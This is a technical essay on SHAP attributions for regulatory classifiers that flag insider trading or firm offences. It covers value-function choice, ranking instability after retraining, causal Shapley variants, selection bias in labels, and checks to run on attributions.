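| Path-dependent, tree tests timing first | 1.525 | 3.125 | 0.95 |

The model still adds 3 for the combination. Yet the conditional interaction value is negative, at −0.65, because half of all large trades now come just before an announcement, so each feature carries much of the same information as the other. An investigator would probably take this value to mean that the two features are overlapping evidence, and miss that the model treats the combination as especially suspicious. Enouen and Liu conclude that interaction indices of this kind cannot distinguish synergy from redundancy.

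The last two rows use the path-dependent function, which is shap's default when it has no comparison data. Size and timing play identical roles in the model and the data, but whichever the tree tests first gets twice the credit. When only the first-tested feature is known, the function averages over the second using case counts that reflect the correlation, but when only the second is known, it averages over the first using overall shares, which ignore the correlation. Jullum and colleagues warn about this bias, and here a correlation of just 0.44 is enough to produce it.

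### Scoring cases that never occur

The marginal function's weakness is that it relies on the model's scores for cases that almost never occur. To work out the expected score when only x₁ = 1 is known, it pairs that trade size with every balance in the comparison group. About one in six of those balances is more than a standard deviation below average, but among real trades of that size, only about one in 740 has a balance that low. The training data contain almost no such cases, so training did little to make the model's scores for them sensible.

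An extreme example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that one feature records whether an account is registered abroad and another whether its owner is a tax resident abroad. In every past case the two answers matched, with 10% of accounts having both features and 90% neither. The classifier learned to score the first group 0 and the second −4. Many rules would produce those scores:

| Rule the model learned | SHAP value of registration | SHAP value of residence | Interaction value |
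|---|---|---|---|
| Add 4 for registration abroad | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Add 4 for residence abroad | 0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Add 2 for each | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Add 4 only if both are abroad | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Add 4 if either is abroad | 1.8 | 1.8 | −3.6 |

These are marginal values for an account with both features. All five models assign the same score to any given past case, but their explanations range from strong synergy to strong redundancy. The conditional function gives 1.8, 1.8 and −3.6 for all five models.

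Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023) point out in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* that two models can agree wherever there are data and still have different SHAP values. They cite experiments in which Slack and colleagues (2020) exploited this to hide the importance of protected features.

Still, the marginal values reflect real differences between the five models. A future account may be registered abroad while its owner lives at home. The first rule would score it 0, a borderline case, and the second would score it −4, a safe one. A validator would want to know this in advance, and the conditional values don't show it.

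### A SHAP value of zero for a feature that matters

Hiabu and colleagues also give an example of a marginal SHAP value that is misleading at an ordinary data point. The model is m = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂. Both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.3. The data point has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, so its score is 1 − 0.7 − 1.4 = −1.1.

When neither feature is known, the expected score is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, because the average of x₁x₂ equals the correlation. The expected score is 1 when only x₁ is known and −0.7 when only x₂ is known. So x₁ adds 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if it comes first and −1.1 + 0.7 = −0.4 if it comes second, for an average of 0.

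Changing x₁ from 1 to its average of 0 would raise the score from −1.1 to −0.7, but a reader could easily conclude from its SHAP value of 0 that x₁ had nothing to do with the score. The SHAP value is 0 because the main effect of x₁ is 0.4 and the interaction value is −0.8, half of which is assigned to x₁ and cancels the main effect.

Hiabu and colleagues conclude that local explanations can't be meaningful with correlated features unless they specify all the interactions. The example supports the advice to look at interactions, but correlation is not really the cause of the zero. With a correlation of 0, the SHAP value of x₁ would be x₁ + x₁x₂, and the same cancellation would occur at x₂ = −1 instead of −0.7. Switching to the conditional function doesn't help much. If the features are jointly normal, the attribution for x₁ becomes about +0.41, even though raising x₁ lowers this case's score.

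Even in a purely additive model, a feature the model uses can have a SHAP value of zero if its effect in that case equals its average effect. Enouen and Liu recommend checking whether a feature's SHAP values vary across many cases before deciding that the model ignores it.

### True to the model or true to the data

The best-known argument for the marginal function comes from Janzing and colleagues (2020). Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, summarize it as a distinction between real-world features and model inputs. A customer's income may affect her account balance, but entering a different income into the model does not change the balance entered. Explaining the model therefore means setting some inputs and leaving the others as they were, which is what the marginal function does. The analyst doesn't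 need to know how the real-world features affect one another.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021) argued for the conditional function. Jullum and colleagues repeat the 2021 paper's main point, that a model's output for implausible combinations of feature values has little practical relevance. If no real customer has that income with that balance, it is hard to see why the model's output for such a customer should influence the explanation of a real one.

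Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) suggested that each side was right about a different question. Michiels and colleagues report that Chen's group called conditional values "true to the data" and marginal values "true to the model." A loan applicant who wants to know which features directly raise the chance of approval needs marginal values. Researchers studying gene expression in a blood cancer need conditional values, which revealed more of the variables that really mattered.

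Michiels and colleagues give two examples with the same model and data but different variable names. In a court, a model predicts reoffending from previous offenses alone, and race is correlated with previous offenses. They want the explanation to give race zero credit, to show that the model doesn't use it. In a hospital, a model predicts heart attacks from heart rate alone, and obesity is correlated with heart rate. They want obesity to get some of the credit in this case, since losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate.

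The court example is less reassuring than suggested, because the scores are still related to race through previous offenses. The hospital example assumes that weight affects heart rate, which a correlation can't establish.

Michiels and colleagues also propose splitting each conditional SHAP value into a direct part and a part that works through correlated features. In the first example above, the whole 0.6 for size is direct, and the whole 0.4 for the balance comes through the correlation. Seeing this split would stop the investigator from misreading the 0.4. But the direct part for size is still 0.6, while its marginal value is 1, so the split can't replace a marginal calculation.

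For regulators, the choice usually follows from what they want to find out:

| Question | Better choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs does the deployed model respond to? | Marginal | An input the model ignores gets zero |
| Did the model learn a special rule for a combination? | Marginal | Conditional values mix the rule with overlap in the data |
| Which facts about a bank are most informative about its score? | Conditional | A fact gets credit even if the model uses only something correlated with it |
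| Is the score related to a protected characteristic that is not an input? | Conditional, with the characteristic added as an unused feature | The marginal value would be zero by definition |

Most requests to explain a flag are of the first two kinds, so the marginal function should probably be the standard, with a warning when the calculation relies heavily on unrealistic cases. The fourth question is the exception, because a firm could truthfully report a marginal value of zero for ethnicity even if the scores differed between ethnic groups.

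### Rankings that flip when the model is retrained

Suppose a firm retrains a model whose score is x₁ and gets one whose score is x₂, which predicts the label equally well. For the trade with both features equal to 1, the marginal attributions for size and the balance change from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1. The conditional attributions change much less, from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, but their order still reverses.

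*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) turned this observation into a theorem about rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values. The theorem states that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if retraining can produce two models that put the same two features in opposite orders. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do. A stable ranking is the same for every retrained model. A complete ranking has no ties.

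The proof is short. Suppose one model gives income a larger attribution than debt, and another gives debt the larger one. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is stable, income also comes first for the second model, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model. If debt comes first instead, the ranking isn't faithful to the first model. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

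Stated this way, the result is nearly obvious, because no single order can match two opposite ones. Caraker and colleagues argue that opposite orders are inevitable if swapping the two features would leave their relationship to the label unchanged, the type of model is not built to favor either one, and training involves some randomness. Each order then occurs half the time. Real features are seldom exactly interchangeable, and the order flips less often as the gap in importance grows relative to its variation between retrained models. If the average gap equals one standard deviation of that variation, about 16% of models have the less common order. At two standard deviations, about 2% do.

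Their experiments confirm that correlation alone is not enough to make two features swap places. On a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumor size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places 48% of the time, but another pair with a correlation of 0.82 did so only 2% of the time. In data on 32,581 consumer loans, the borrower's age and the length of the credit history had a correlation of 0.86 but never swapped, because age mattered about three times as much. Of 77 public datasets, each used to train 20 boosted-tree models, 68% had at least one correlated pair for which more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority. A dataset needs only one such pair to be counted, which partly explains why the figure was 93% for datasets with 20 or more features and 35% for smaller ones.

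In the experiment most relevant to a regulator, Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications. Five of the eight features were kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, with correlations of 0.7. They trained 25 models and recorded the main reason for refusing each applicant under each model. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason depended on the model used. That figure doesn't show how evenly the models were divided, and the most common swap was between salary and bonus. A lender that gave "income" as the reason would have told applicants affected by that swap the same thing under either model.

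Some of the other numbers need careful interpretation. The breast cancer experiment changed the test data along with the model. When the test data was held constant, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%. The paper's results also conflict on how different two features must be before their order becomes stable. For a correlation of 0.9 and effects of 1.1 and 0.9, the order flips 48% of the time in one set of results and never in another. Caraker and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for conditional attributions, but the accompanying experiment used shap's interventional mode, which computes marginal attributions. They acknowledge that the experiment isn't a definitive test.

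They also claim that an audit for hidden discrimination is no better than a coin flip if it tests whether a proxy for a protected characteristic, such as a zip code, ranks above a correlated and equally important feature. That is true of a claim about all the models a lender might have trained. An auditor examining the deployed model is in a better position, because that model has one set of attributions, which don't change unless the model does. The auditor's conclusion may not hold for next year's version.

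Fixing the random seed makes a ranking reproducible but not robust. When Caraker and colleagues turned off random sampling during training, all 50 models gave the same ranking. When they kept the seed fixed and trained each model on a different 80% of the data, 45 pairs became unstable. A firm that refreshes its data every quarter can expect similar instability.

### What each remedy gives up

The simplest remedy is grouping, which treats size and balance as one feature and reports a single number for both. For the trade with both features equal to 1, that number is 1 whether the score is x₁ or x₂, and whether the value function is marginal or conditional. In the foreign accounts example, it is 3.6 for all five rules. The choice of value function therefore no longer matters if the group is independent of the other features. Grouping also removes most of the instability from retraining.

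Grouping features hides which member of the group mattered and whether the members interacted. In Hiabu and colleagues' example, the report would show only −1.7 for the pair. A group should never combine a protected characteristic with a legitimate feature, since that would hide what an auditor is looking for. There is no agreed cutoff for grouping. Caraker and colleagues usually group features with correlations above 0.5 but used 0.3 for one credit dataset, while Gnasso recommends grouping from about 0.9.

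The value given to a group of features also depends on how it is calculated. For the laundering rule that adds 6 when three features are all present, a group of two of those features gets 4 if the analyst adds their SHAP values, but 3 if the Shapley formula treats the group as a single feature from the start. The record of settings should include the method used.

Dropping one of the correlated features and retraining gives a simpler but different model, with fewer ways to divide the credit. If the score was x₁ + x₂ and the developers remove the balance, the closest they can get with size alone is 1.8x₁. This loses 10% of the variance in the original score, and two trades of the same size now score the same whatever the balance. Size gets all the credit, including the part that reflects the balance, so the explanation looks cleaner but is no more informative about the world. Dropping features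 can also change the ranking of the remaining features, as happened with an insider-trading model discussed in the next section. Replacing the features with uncorrelated mathematical combinations of them keeps more of the information, but few investigators could use a flag attributed to "component 2".

Conditional estimators such as those in shapr avoid scoring impossible cases, but they can give a nonzero value to a feature the model doesn't use. They also require the analyst to estimate how the features depend on one another, which is hardest when the correlation is strongest. In Gnasso's simulations with a correlation of 0.9, 95% intervals contained the true importance only 73% and 68% of the time for the two correlated features, and larger samples did not fix this. Accuracy also fell when the features were more strongly dependent at low values than the method assumed. Financial data often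 show this pattern in a crisis, and flagged cases tend to be unusual ones. A validator should ask to see the measures that Jullum and colleagues' software provides for comparing its estimation methods.

Caraker and colleagues favor retraining the model many times and averaging the attributions, a procedure they call DASH. It doesn't change the deployed model or its predictions. DASH reports features as tied when the average can't separate them, which makes the ranking more stable but no longer complete. The obvious drawback is computing time, since they recommend training at least 25 models.

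Twenty-five models may be far too few for closely matched features. Caraker and colleagues' headline claim that averaging 25 models brings the flip rate below 1% comes from simulated data. For the two tumor measurements, averages of 25 models still disagreed about 30% of the time. The rate fell to zero with averages of 50, but there were only 50 models in total, so there was only one possible average and nothing to compare it with. By their formula, a 5% flip rate would require about 120 models. The same doubt applies to the loan simulation, where they report that averaging made every applicant's main reason stable. A convincing test would compare averages from separate sets of models.

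A more serious drawback for regulators is that the average includes models that did not raise the flag. Suppose the deployed model's score is x₁, its one retrained version's score is x₂, and a trade has x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0.5. The averaged marginal attributions are 0.75 for size and 0.25 for the balance, which add up to 1 instead of the trade's actual score of 1.5. The party contesting the flag would get an explanation that also credits the balance, which the deployed model does not use. For explanations of a particular model, Caraker and colleagues themselves suggest reporting its own SHAP values next to the average, with a warning about instability. This is better for a flag because the deployed model's attributions explain the decision, while the retrained models show how much of the explanation would still hold after the next update.

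## Attributions and claims about causes

An attribution explains only the model's score. Even if it is exact and survives retraining, it is not evidence of why anyone broke the law. Readers who see "+2.385 for a large trade" can easily go further and conclude that the trade's size is part of what made it unlawful.

### Score, label and conduct

Someone who reports that size mattered to the flagged trade could be making any of three claims:

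| Claim | For the flagged trade | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The feature moved the score | The model scored the trade higher because it was large | The model and a stated comparison group |
| The feature influenced the label | Large trades are more likely to end in an enforcement record | Knowledge of how the agency finds and records cases |
| The feature caused the conduct | The size of the trade led the trader to break the law | An experiment, or a good account of everything else that affects conduct |

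SHAP values support only the claim about the score. The claim about the label could be true even if large trades are unlawful no more often than small ones, because investigators may notice large trades more. The claim about conduct probably reverses the order of events. A trader with a tip buys heavily just before the announcement, so the tip explains both the size and the timing. A smaller trade would have scored lower and might have escaped notice, but the trader would still have had the tip.

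The software's vocabulary makes the confusion worse. The shap library calls the marginal value function "interventional", a word statisticians normally use for changing something in the world and observing the result. The reasoning behind the term comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), who drew the earlier distinction between real-world features and model inputs in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They explicitly excluded causal relations outside the computer, where the thing being predicted may cause the features, as the tip does here. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) called their own method "causal" because "interventional" already had this narrower meaning.

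*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sets out when changing a model's input can reveal a cause in the world. In their example, a model predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales figure raises the prediction, but ice cream sales don't cause drownings. For a change in the prediction to identify a direct cause, the model has to reproduce the probabilities in the data exactly, and the data have to reflect the causal structure faithfully. No feature can be a consequence of the outcome, and no direct cause can be missing. Cheng and colleagues relax the last condition if an observed feature stands in for the missing cause, but this produces some false positives. If a missing cause is unconnected to any feature, they rule out a causal reading.

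A model meant to detect insider dealing usually doesn't meet these conditions, because trade size and timing result from the conduct. The data also lacks many of the reasons people break the law.

### When inspections decide the labels

Even a feature that comes before the conduct can mislead if the labels depend on where the agency inspected. Suppose city firms and rural firms offend equally often, but the agency inspects far more city firms because its inspectors work nearby. It picks firms at random within each group, and an inspection always finds any offense.

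| | City firms | Rural firms |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that offend | 10% | 10% |
| Firms inspected | 50% | 10% |
| Firms with a recorded offense | 5% | 1% |
| Log-odds of a recorded offense | −2.94 | −4.60 |

A classifier trained on the records, with location as its only feature, scores city firms 1.65 higher. If half of the comparison group are city firms, the base value is −3.77 and a city firm's location gets +0.83. (The match with the base value of the two-feature model is a coincidence.)

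The attribution is right about the model. The claim about the label is also true, since being in the city makes a record five times as likely. But the +0.83 is wrong as a statement about conduct, because location doesn't affect whether a firm offends. Comparing the predictions with new records wouldn't expose this error, since 5% of city firms do end up with a record. Collecting more records of the same kind would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

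The error can also grow if the agency uses the scores to decide which firms to inspect. If the groups are the same size and the agency then inspects 55% of city firms and 5% of rural ones, the recorded rates become 5.5% and 0.5%. The attribution for a city location rises from 0.83 to 1.22, although no firm has changed its behavior.

Removing location from the model helps little if a closely correlated feature replaces it. Suppose the developers use the firm's telephone area code instead, which matches the location for 90% of firms in each group. The recorded rates by area code are then 4.6% and 1.4%, and a city code gets an attribution of +0.61, about three-quarters of the original. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns about the same problem in lending, where training data can perpetuate past discrimination against whole neighborhoods and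 other features can stand in for a deleted characteristic.

Training only on inspected firms would work here because inspections are random. The offense rate is 10% in both groups, so location would get an attribution of zero. Suppose instead that rural inspectors follow up complaints, so that they inspect 25% of offenders and about 8% of other firms. They still inspect 10% of rural firms overall, but 25% of those they inspect have offended. A model trained on inspected firms would then give a city location an attribution of −0.55, making rural firms look worse even though both groups offend at the same rate.

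The agency therefore needs to know how it chose whom to inspect. If it set aside some inspections for firms picked at random, it could measure conduct directly. With 1,000 such inspections in each group, the typical error in each offense rate would be about one percentage point. These inspections would show whether city firms offend more, but not whether being in the city is the reason.

### Interactions without joint action

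Selective labels can create interactions too. Suppose that 10% of trades are unlawful whatever their size or timing. Investigators look into half of the trades that are both large and made just before an announcement, but only 5% of the rest. The recorded rates are 5% for trades with both features and 0.5% for all others. If an analyst compares a trade that has both features with one that has neither, the main effects are zero and the interaction value is

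−2.94 + 5.29 + 5.29 − 5.29 = 2.35

The model has learned a real rule, the one investigators use to open cases. Taking the 2.35 as evidence that size and timing together indicate a tip would be circular, because the agency's suspicion would be used to confirm itself.

Even with perfect labels, an interaction value would not show whether two factors acted together to cause an offense, because it measures only departure from addition on the chosen scale. Suppose that 1% of traders offend in any case, that debt independently causes 20% of those who have it to offend, and that a talkative colleague has the same effect on 20% of those who have one. Neither factor changes the effect of the other. The offense rate is 20.8% with either factor alone and 36.6% with both. In log-odds, the interaction value for a trader with both factors, compared with one who has neither, is −2.47. It arises because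 some traders would have offended for either reason but can offend only once, and because independent causes do not combine by adding log-odds.

### An insider-trading study that tests for causes

In *Detecting and Explaining Unlawful Insider Trading*, Neupane, Griva and colleagues (2025) tried to get from attributions to causes by adding a second method. They began with the forms on which American company insiders must report their trades within 48 hours. To label trades as unlawful, they compared the names on the forms with those of defendants in Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) complaints and accepted matches of over 85%. This gave 1,992 unlawful trades, and they added 1,992 randomly selected lawful ones. Each trade had 110 features, mostly financial ratios and market measures for the company.

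The boosted-tree classifier was right 99% of the time on this balanced data, but its flags would be less reliable in a market where unlawful trades are rare. It wrongly flagged about 0.9% of lawful trades, so if one trade in a thousand were unlawful, about 90% of its flags would be wrong. The test may also have been too easy, because trades at the same company around the same time have nearly identical financial ratios, and the study describes no step to keep such trades out of both the training and test data. The model could therefore have scored well partly by recognizing companies.

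In the first SHAP ranking, return was the most important feature, followed by measures of debt, liquidity and profit margin. Neupane and colleagues then grouped correlated features, kept one from each group, and ranked them again. Market beta, which measures how strongly a share moves with the market, now ranked first. Return fell to sixth, and the debt, liquidity and margin measures dropped out of the top eight.

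They then used causal forests to estimate the effect of each of those eight features. A causal forest compares cases that differ in one feature, called the treatment, but are similar in the other measured features. Its trees split the data where the estimated effect differs most. One part of the data determines the splits and another part estimates the effects, which reduces the risk of finding patterns in noise. (The study's printed formula for the estimate has a plus sign where there should be a minus, though the researchers used a standard software package for the calculation.)

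| Feature | SHAP plot after removing correlated features | Estimated effect on unlawful trading |
|---|---|---|
| Market beta | Low values point to unlawful | Negative, significant |
| Price-to-book ratio | Low values point to unlawful | Negative, significant |
| Spread of return | Mixed | Slightly negative, significant |
| Trader is a director | Points to unlawful | Positive, p < 0.001 |
| Price to operating earnings | Mixed | Near zero, p = 0.423 |
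| Past return | Mixed | −0.864, p = 0.038 |
| Exposure to value shares | Mixed | Not significant |
| Purchase or sale | Almost none | Not significant |

Neupane and colleagues conclude that being a director "directly increases the likelihood" of unlawful insider trading and that higher past returns reduce it. The study's design doesn't support this causal wording.

The labels are the most basic problem. A complaint is an allegation, and the SEC chooses whom to pursue. If it watches directors more closely, they will face more complaints even if they offend no more often than other insiders. A causal forest can't correct for this. Applied to the city and rural firms, it would estimate that a city location raises the rate of recorded offenses by 4 percentage points, but that estimate would be wrong for actual offenses. Name matching adds further errors. "Robert Allen" and "Robert Allan" match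 at 92%, and the study doesn't mention checking whether a matched trade was one that the complaint was about. Some trades labeled lawful may also be unlawful trades that nobody caught.

Unmeasured confounders are another problem. A confounder affects both the treatment and the outcome, and a causal forest can only adjust for the ones in its data. For example, an undervalued company may be more likely to attract a takeover bid, and a secret bid gives insiders something to trade on. If the financial features don't capture the bid, the forest may attribute the bid's effect to the company's low price-to-book ratio. Neupane and colleagues leave unobserved confounding to future work. They also say that the low correlations among their remaining features ensure robust causal inference, but these correlations provide no information about features missing from the data.

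It is also unclear what it would mean to "treat" a company with a higher price-to-book ratio, which compares its market value with the value of its assets in the accounts. The ratio would rise if investors became more optimistic, the company wrote down its assets, or a takeover rumor spread. These changes would probably affect insiders' behavior very differently, so there is no single effect to estimate. Being a director makes more sense as a treatment because an appointment is a definite event that gives someone access to information.

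The estimate for past return also has problems. The researchers standardized their numerical features, so one unit should be one standard deviation. Taken literally, the estimate implies that raising every trade's past return by that much would lower the share of unlawful trades from 50% to −36%, which is impossible. At most, the estimate's sign is informative, and the evidence for the sign is weak. With eight tests, a common correction would require a p-value below about 0.006. Trades by the same person are also not independent, and the study describes no adjustment for this.

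Even a sound estimate from the balanced sample would not apply to the market. Suppose half of all traders have a feature that raises their rate of unlawful trading from 0.1% to 0.2%. In a sample with equal numbers of lawful and unlawful trades, the rates would be about 40% without the feature and 57% with it, so an effect of 0.1 percentage points would look like one of about 17 points.

The paper's interpretations also show how easy it is to make up an explanation for a result. Neupane and colleagues suggest that higher returns go with less unlawful trading because insiders become more cautious when returns are low, but that caution would produce the opposite pattern. In one place they explain the effect of the price-to-book ratio by insiders exploiting undervalued companies, and in another by insiders exploiting overvalued ones. They mistakenly treat market beta as a measure of market volatility.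 They also say its negative effect contrasts with the SHAP plot, although low beta is associated with unlawful trading in both.

The researchers regard the broad agreement between the SHAP ranking and the causal forests as indirect proof that both are credible. But the two methods used the same trades and labels, so any errors in that data would affect both. The study does support the predictive claim that these features help separate trades by people whose names resemble those of SEC defendants from randomly chosen trades by other insiders.

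### Shapley values that use a causal graph

Other researchers have built causal knowledge into the Shapley value. Their methods start from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. The methods differ in how much of the graph they need and in whether they explain the model's score or the real outcome.

Asymmetric Shapley values need only a partial causal order of the features. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use the conditional value function and average over only the feature orders in which known causes come before their effects. They tested the method on a model that predicted from census data whether someone earned over $50,000. Age, sex, race and native country had to come before features such as education, occupation and marital status. Sex had a small ordinary Shapley value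 but the largest asymmetric one, because much of its association with income came through the later features.

A drawback is that features with the same role no longer get the same credit. In the two-feature model, size and timing are independent, but if an analyst specifies that size comes first, the whole interaction value goes to timing, the later feature. Size then gets 1.17 and timing gets 3.6, instead of 2.385 each. Heskes and colleagues criticized the method for this, using a similar example in which adding a causal link of zero strength changed the attributions.

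Their own causal Shapley values keep all the orders and change the value function instead:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

The do() means somebody sets the known features in the real world and lets the effects reach the other features. The analyst has to supply a partial causal order and, for correlated features with no order between them, say whether they share a common cause or influence each other. The shapr package described by Jullum and colleagues can calculate both asymmetric and causal values from this information.

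The earlier example of trade size and account balance shows what the graph changes. The two have a correlation of 0.8, both equal 1 for the flagged trade, and the score is simply the size. Heskes and colleagues considered four explanations for a correlation like this:

| Why size and balance are correlated | Asymmetric: size, balance | Causal: size, balance |
|---|---|---|
| A larger balance leads to larger trades | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.4 |
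| Larger trades lead to a larger balance | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| The trader's wealth affects both | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |

The model and the data are the same in every row, so only outside knowledge can determine which row applies. The marginal values are always 1 and 0, and the conditional values are always 0.6 and 0.4.

Interaction values also depend on the causal graph. For the additive score of size plus balance, the causal interaction value is −0.8 if balance affects size, 0 if wealth affects both, and −1.6 if each affects the other. But causal Shapley values still explain the model's score. They describe how changes in the world would affect the score through the features, and they would give the same misleading +0.83 for a city location.

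### Explaining the outcome instead of the score

*On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) presents do-Shapley values, which explain the real outcome instead of the model's score. They require a causal graph that includes the outcome and its causes, not just the order of the features. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) contrasts this full graph with the partial order that causal Shapley values need.

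In the inspection example, suppose the graph has an arrow from location to inspection and another from inspection to a recorded offense. For a city firm that the agency inspected, the probability of a record starts at 3%, the average for the two groups. Setting location to the city raises it to 5%, and setting inspection to "yes" raises it to 10%, wherever the firm is. Location therefore gets 1 percentage point and inspection gets 6. This is a much better account of the record than +0.83 for location, because it attributes most of the increase to inspection. If the outcome in the graph is offending instead of being recorded, both get zero, but calculating that requires knowing or assuming something about the firms that nobody inspected.

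An analyst also has to check whether the available data can determine the effects. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, proved that checking the effect of each feature separately is enough, so there is no need to check every group of features. They also made the calculation faster by skipping redundant interventions, such as setting a firm's location once its inspection is fixed, and extended the method to interaction values. Their experiments used graphs learned from real datasets and assumed those graphs were correct. The results therefore show that the calculation works, but they do not test whether the graphs were right. The researchers left the effect of graph errors to future work.

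For insider dealing, do-Shapley values have a different drawback. Changing the size of a trade doesn't change whether the trader had a tip, so every feature that is a consequence of the tip gets zero. That is correct but gives an investigator nothing to work with. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, designed their method partly for outcomes that cause the features. It observes the feature of interest but intervenes on the features that serve as its context:

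$$\phi_i^{cc} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_i, do(x_S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(x_S)]\Bigr)$$

Here Y is the real outcome. The cc-Shapley value is meant to remove a false association that arises when two causes share an effect. In Martin and Haufe's example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Diabetes and carbohydrates both raise blood glucose. Once the glucose level is known, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, because it offers another explanation for the high reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make carbohydrates look protective, whereas the cc-Shapley value for carbohydrates is zero.

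The same thing can happen with trades. Suppose that 10% of traders have a tip and half have a portfolio to rebalance, independently of each other. Traders make a large trade if they have either reason, and otherwise they don't. A model estimates the probability of a tip perfectly from the trade's size and whether there was a portfolio to rebalance. For a large trade by someone who was rebalancing, the probability is 10%, the same as the starting value. The five methods divide this zero difference as follows, in percentage points:

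| Method | Large trade | Rebalancing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional SHAP | 4.1 | −4.1 | 0 |
| Asymmetric (rebalancing first) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal | 22.5 | −22.5 | 0 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 4.1 | 0 | 4.1 |

Rebalancing doesn't prevent tips, so as a causal claim its cc-Shapley value of zero is right and the negative values are wrong. Martin and Haufe found the same signs for carbohydrates when they ran the other methods on the breakfast example. An investigator deciding whether to pursue the trade should still care about the −4.1, because rebalancing is an innocent explanation that cancels the suspicion raised by the trade's size. The conditional interaction value of −8.2 points reflects this. The negative attribution is misleading only if someone presents it as causal.

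The cc-Shapley values also don't add up to the change in the prediction, as the last row shows, so they can't replace SHAP values in a record that has to account for the whole score.

### Who could supply the graph

A regulator cannot learn from any of these methods whether its causal graph is right. Frye and colleagues note that the full graph behind a machine-learning dataset is rarely known, and that methods for learning graphs from data vary widely in performance. Data may not be enough, since all four explanations for the correlation between size and balance fit the same observations. The number of possible connections also grows quickly as features are added. A complete graph for the 110 features in the insider-trading study would require decisions about how to connect 5,995 pairs of features, not counting the outcome.

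Some parts of the causal diagram are easier to supply than others. Dates can establish that a firm chose its location before it made a trade, and accounting rules determine how a ratio depends on its components. Supervisors and investigators know how they choose cases, so an agency often knows more about how conduct leads to a record than about how circumstances lead to conduct. A bank may understand its customers' behavior better than its regulator does, but it also has an interest in the result. In the size and balance example, a bank that wanted to keep account balance out of the explanation could say that wealth affects both features, which would reduce the causal attribution for balance from 0.4 to 0 without changing the model.

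A regulator should ask for the reasons behind each arrow in the causal graph that affects the result, and have someone independent of the model's developers review them. Where experts disagree about the graph, the analyst can repeat the calculation for each plausible version. An attribution that changes with the graph shouldn't appear in a case file as a finding about causes.

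## Testing an attribution before relying on it

An attribution can be wrong about the model even if nobody treats it as a claim about causes. It may contain a mistake, depend on chance, or measure something other than what the investigator wanted to know, and still look plausible. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites fieldwork at a company where managers judged a model useful because its top features matched their business intuition. Five tests check more than plausibility, and each detects a different failure.

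### Sums and repeated runs

The first test is to add up the entries. For the flagged trade, the base value, the two main effects and both halves of the interaction value give −3.77 + 1.17 + 1.17 + 1.215 + 1.215 = 1. An analyst who forgets one of the halves gets −0.215, which is below the threshold, so the explanation would describe an unflagged trade. A wrong total can also mean that the attributions are on a different scale from the score, or that they come from another version of the model. To catch a version mismatch, the analyst should compare the total with the score recorded when the trade was flagged, not one recalculated later.

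The second test is to repeat the calculation with a new random draw, which shows whether the reasons come from sampling noise. With 100 comparison trades, the attribution for size has a typical error of 0.09, so two runs will typically differ by about 0.13. If two features' attributions are closer than that, their order is unreliable. Reusing the same random seed would hide this noise. TreeSHAP with saved comparison rows is deterministic, so if two runs differ, the settings or the software must have changed.

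### Changing the choices behind the explanation

The third test changes the comparison group, the value function and the model's training run, one at a time, to detect reasons that depend on a choice the reader may not know about. For the flagged trade, size and timing get equal credit against three of the four comparison groups used earlier, but size gets less than timing, only 0.265, against peers who mostly make large trades. Timing therefore passes as a main reason, while size passes only for readers who want a comparison with the whole market.

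An explanation can fail this test and still be correct. The marginal and conditional value functions measure different things, so they can disagree even about the sign of an interaction, as they did when size and timing were correlated. When they disagree, the analyst should state the value function next to the number. If correlated features swap places in the explanation when the firm retrains the model, the stated reason still holds for the deployed model but may not hold after the next update.

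The analyst should decide what counts as passing before seeing the results. One possible rule is that the same two features must rank highest in nine out of ten retrained models. Without such a rule, the analyst can easily keep trying comparison groups until the preferred reason ranks first.

### Recovering a known rule

The fourth test compares attributions with a known set of true reasons, which nobody has for a real classifier. The analyst keeps the features of real cases, so that their correlations stay realistic, and replaces the labels with ones generated by a known rule. The analyst then trains the same kind of classifier on the new labels and explains it with the same software and settings.

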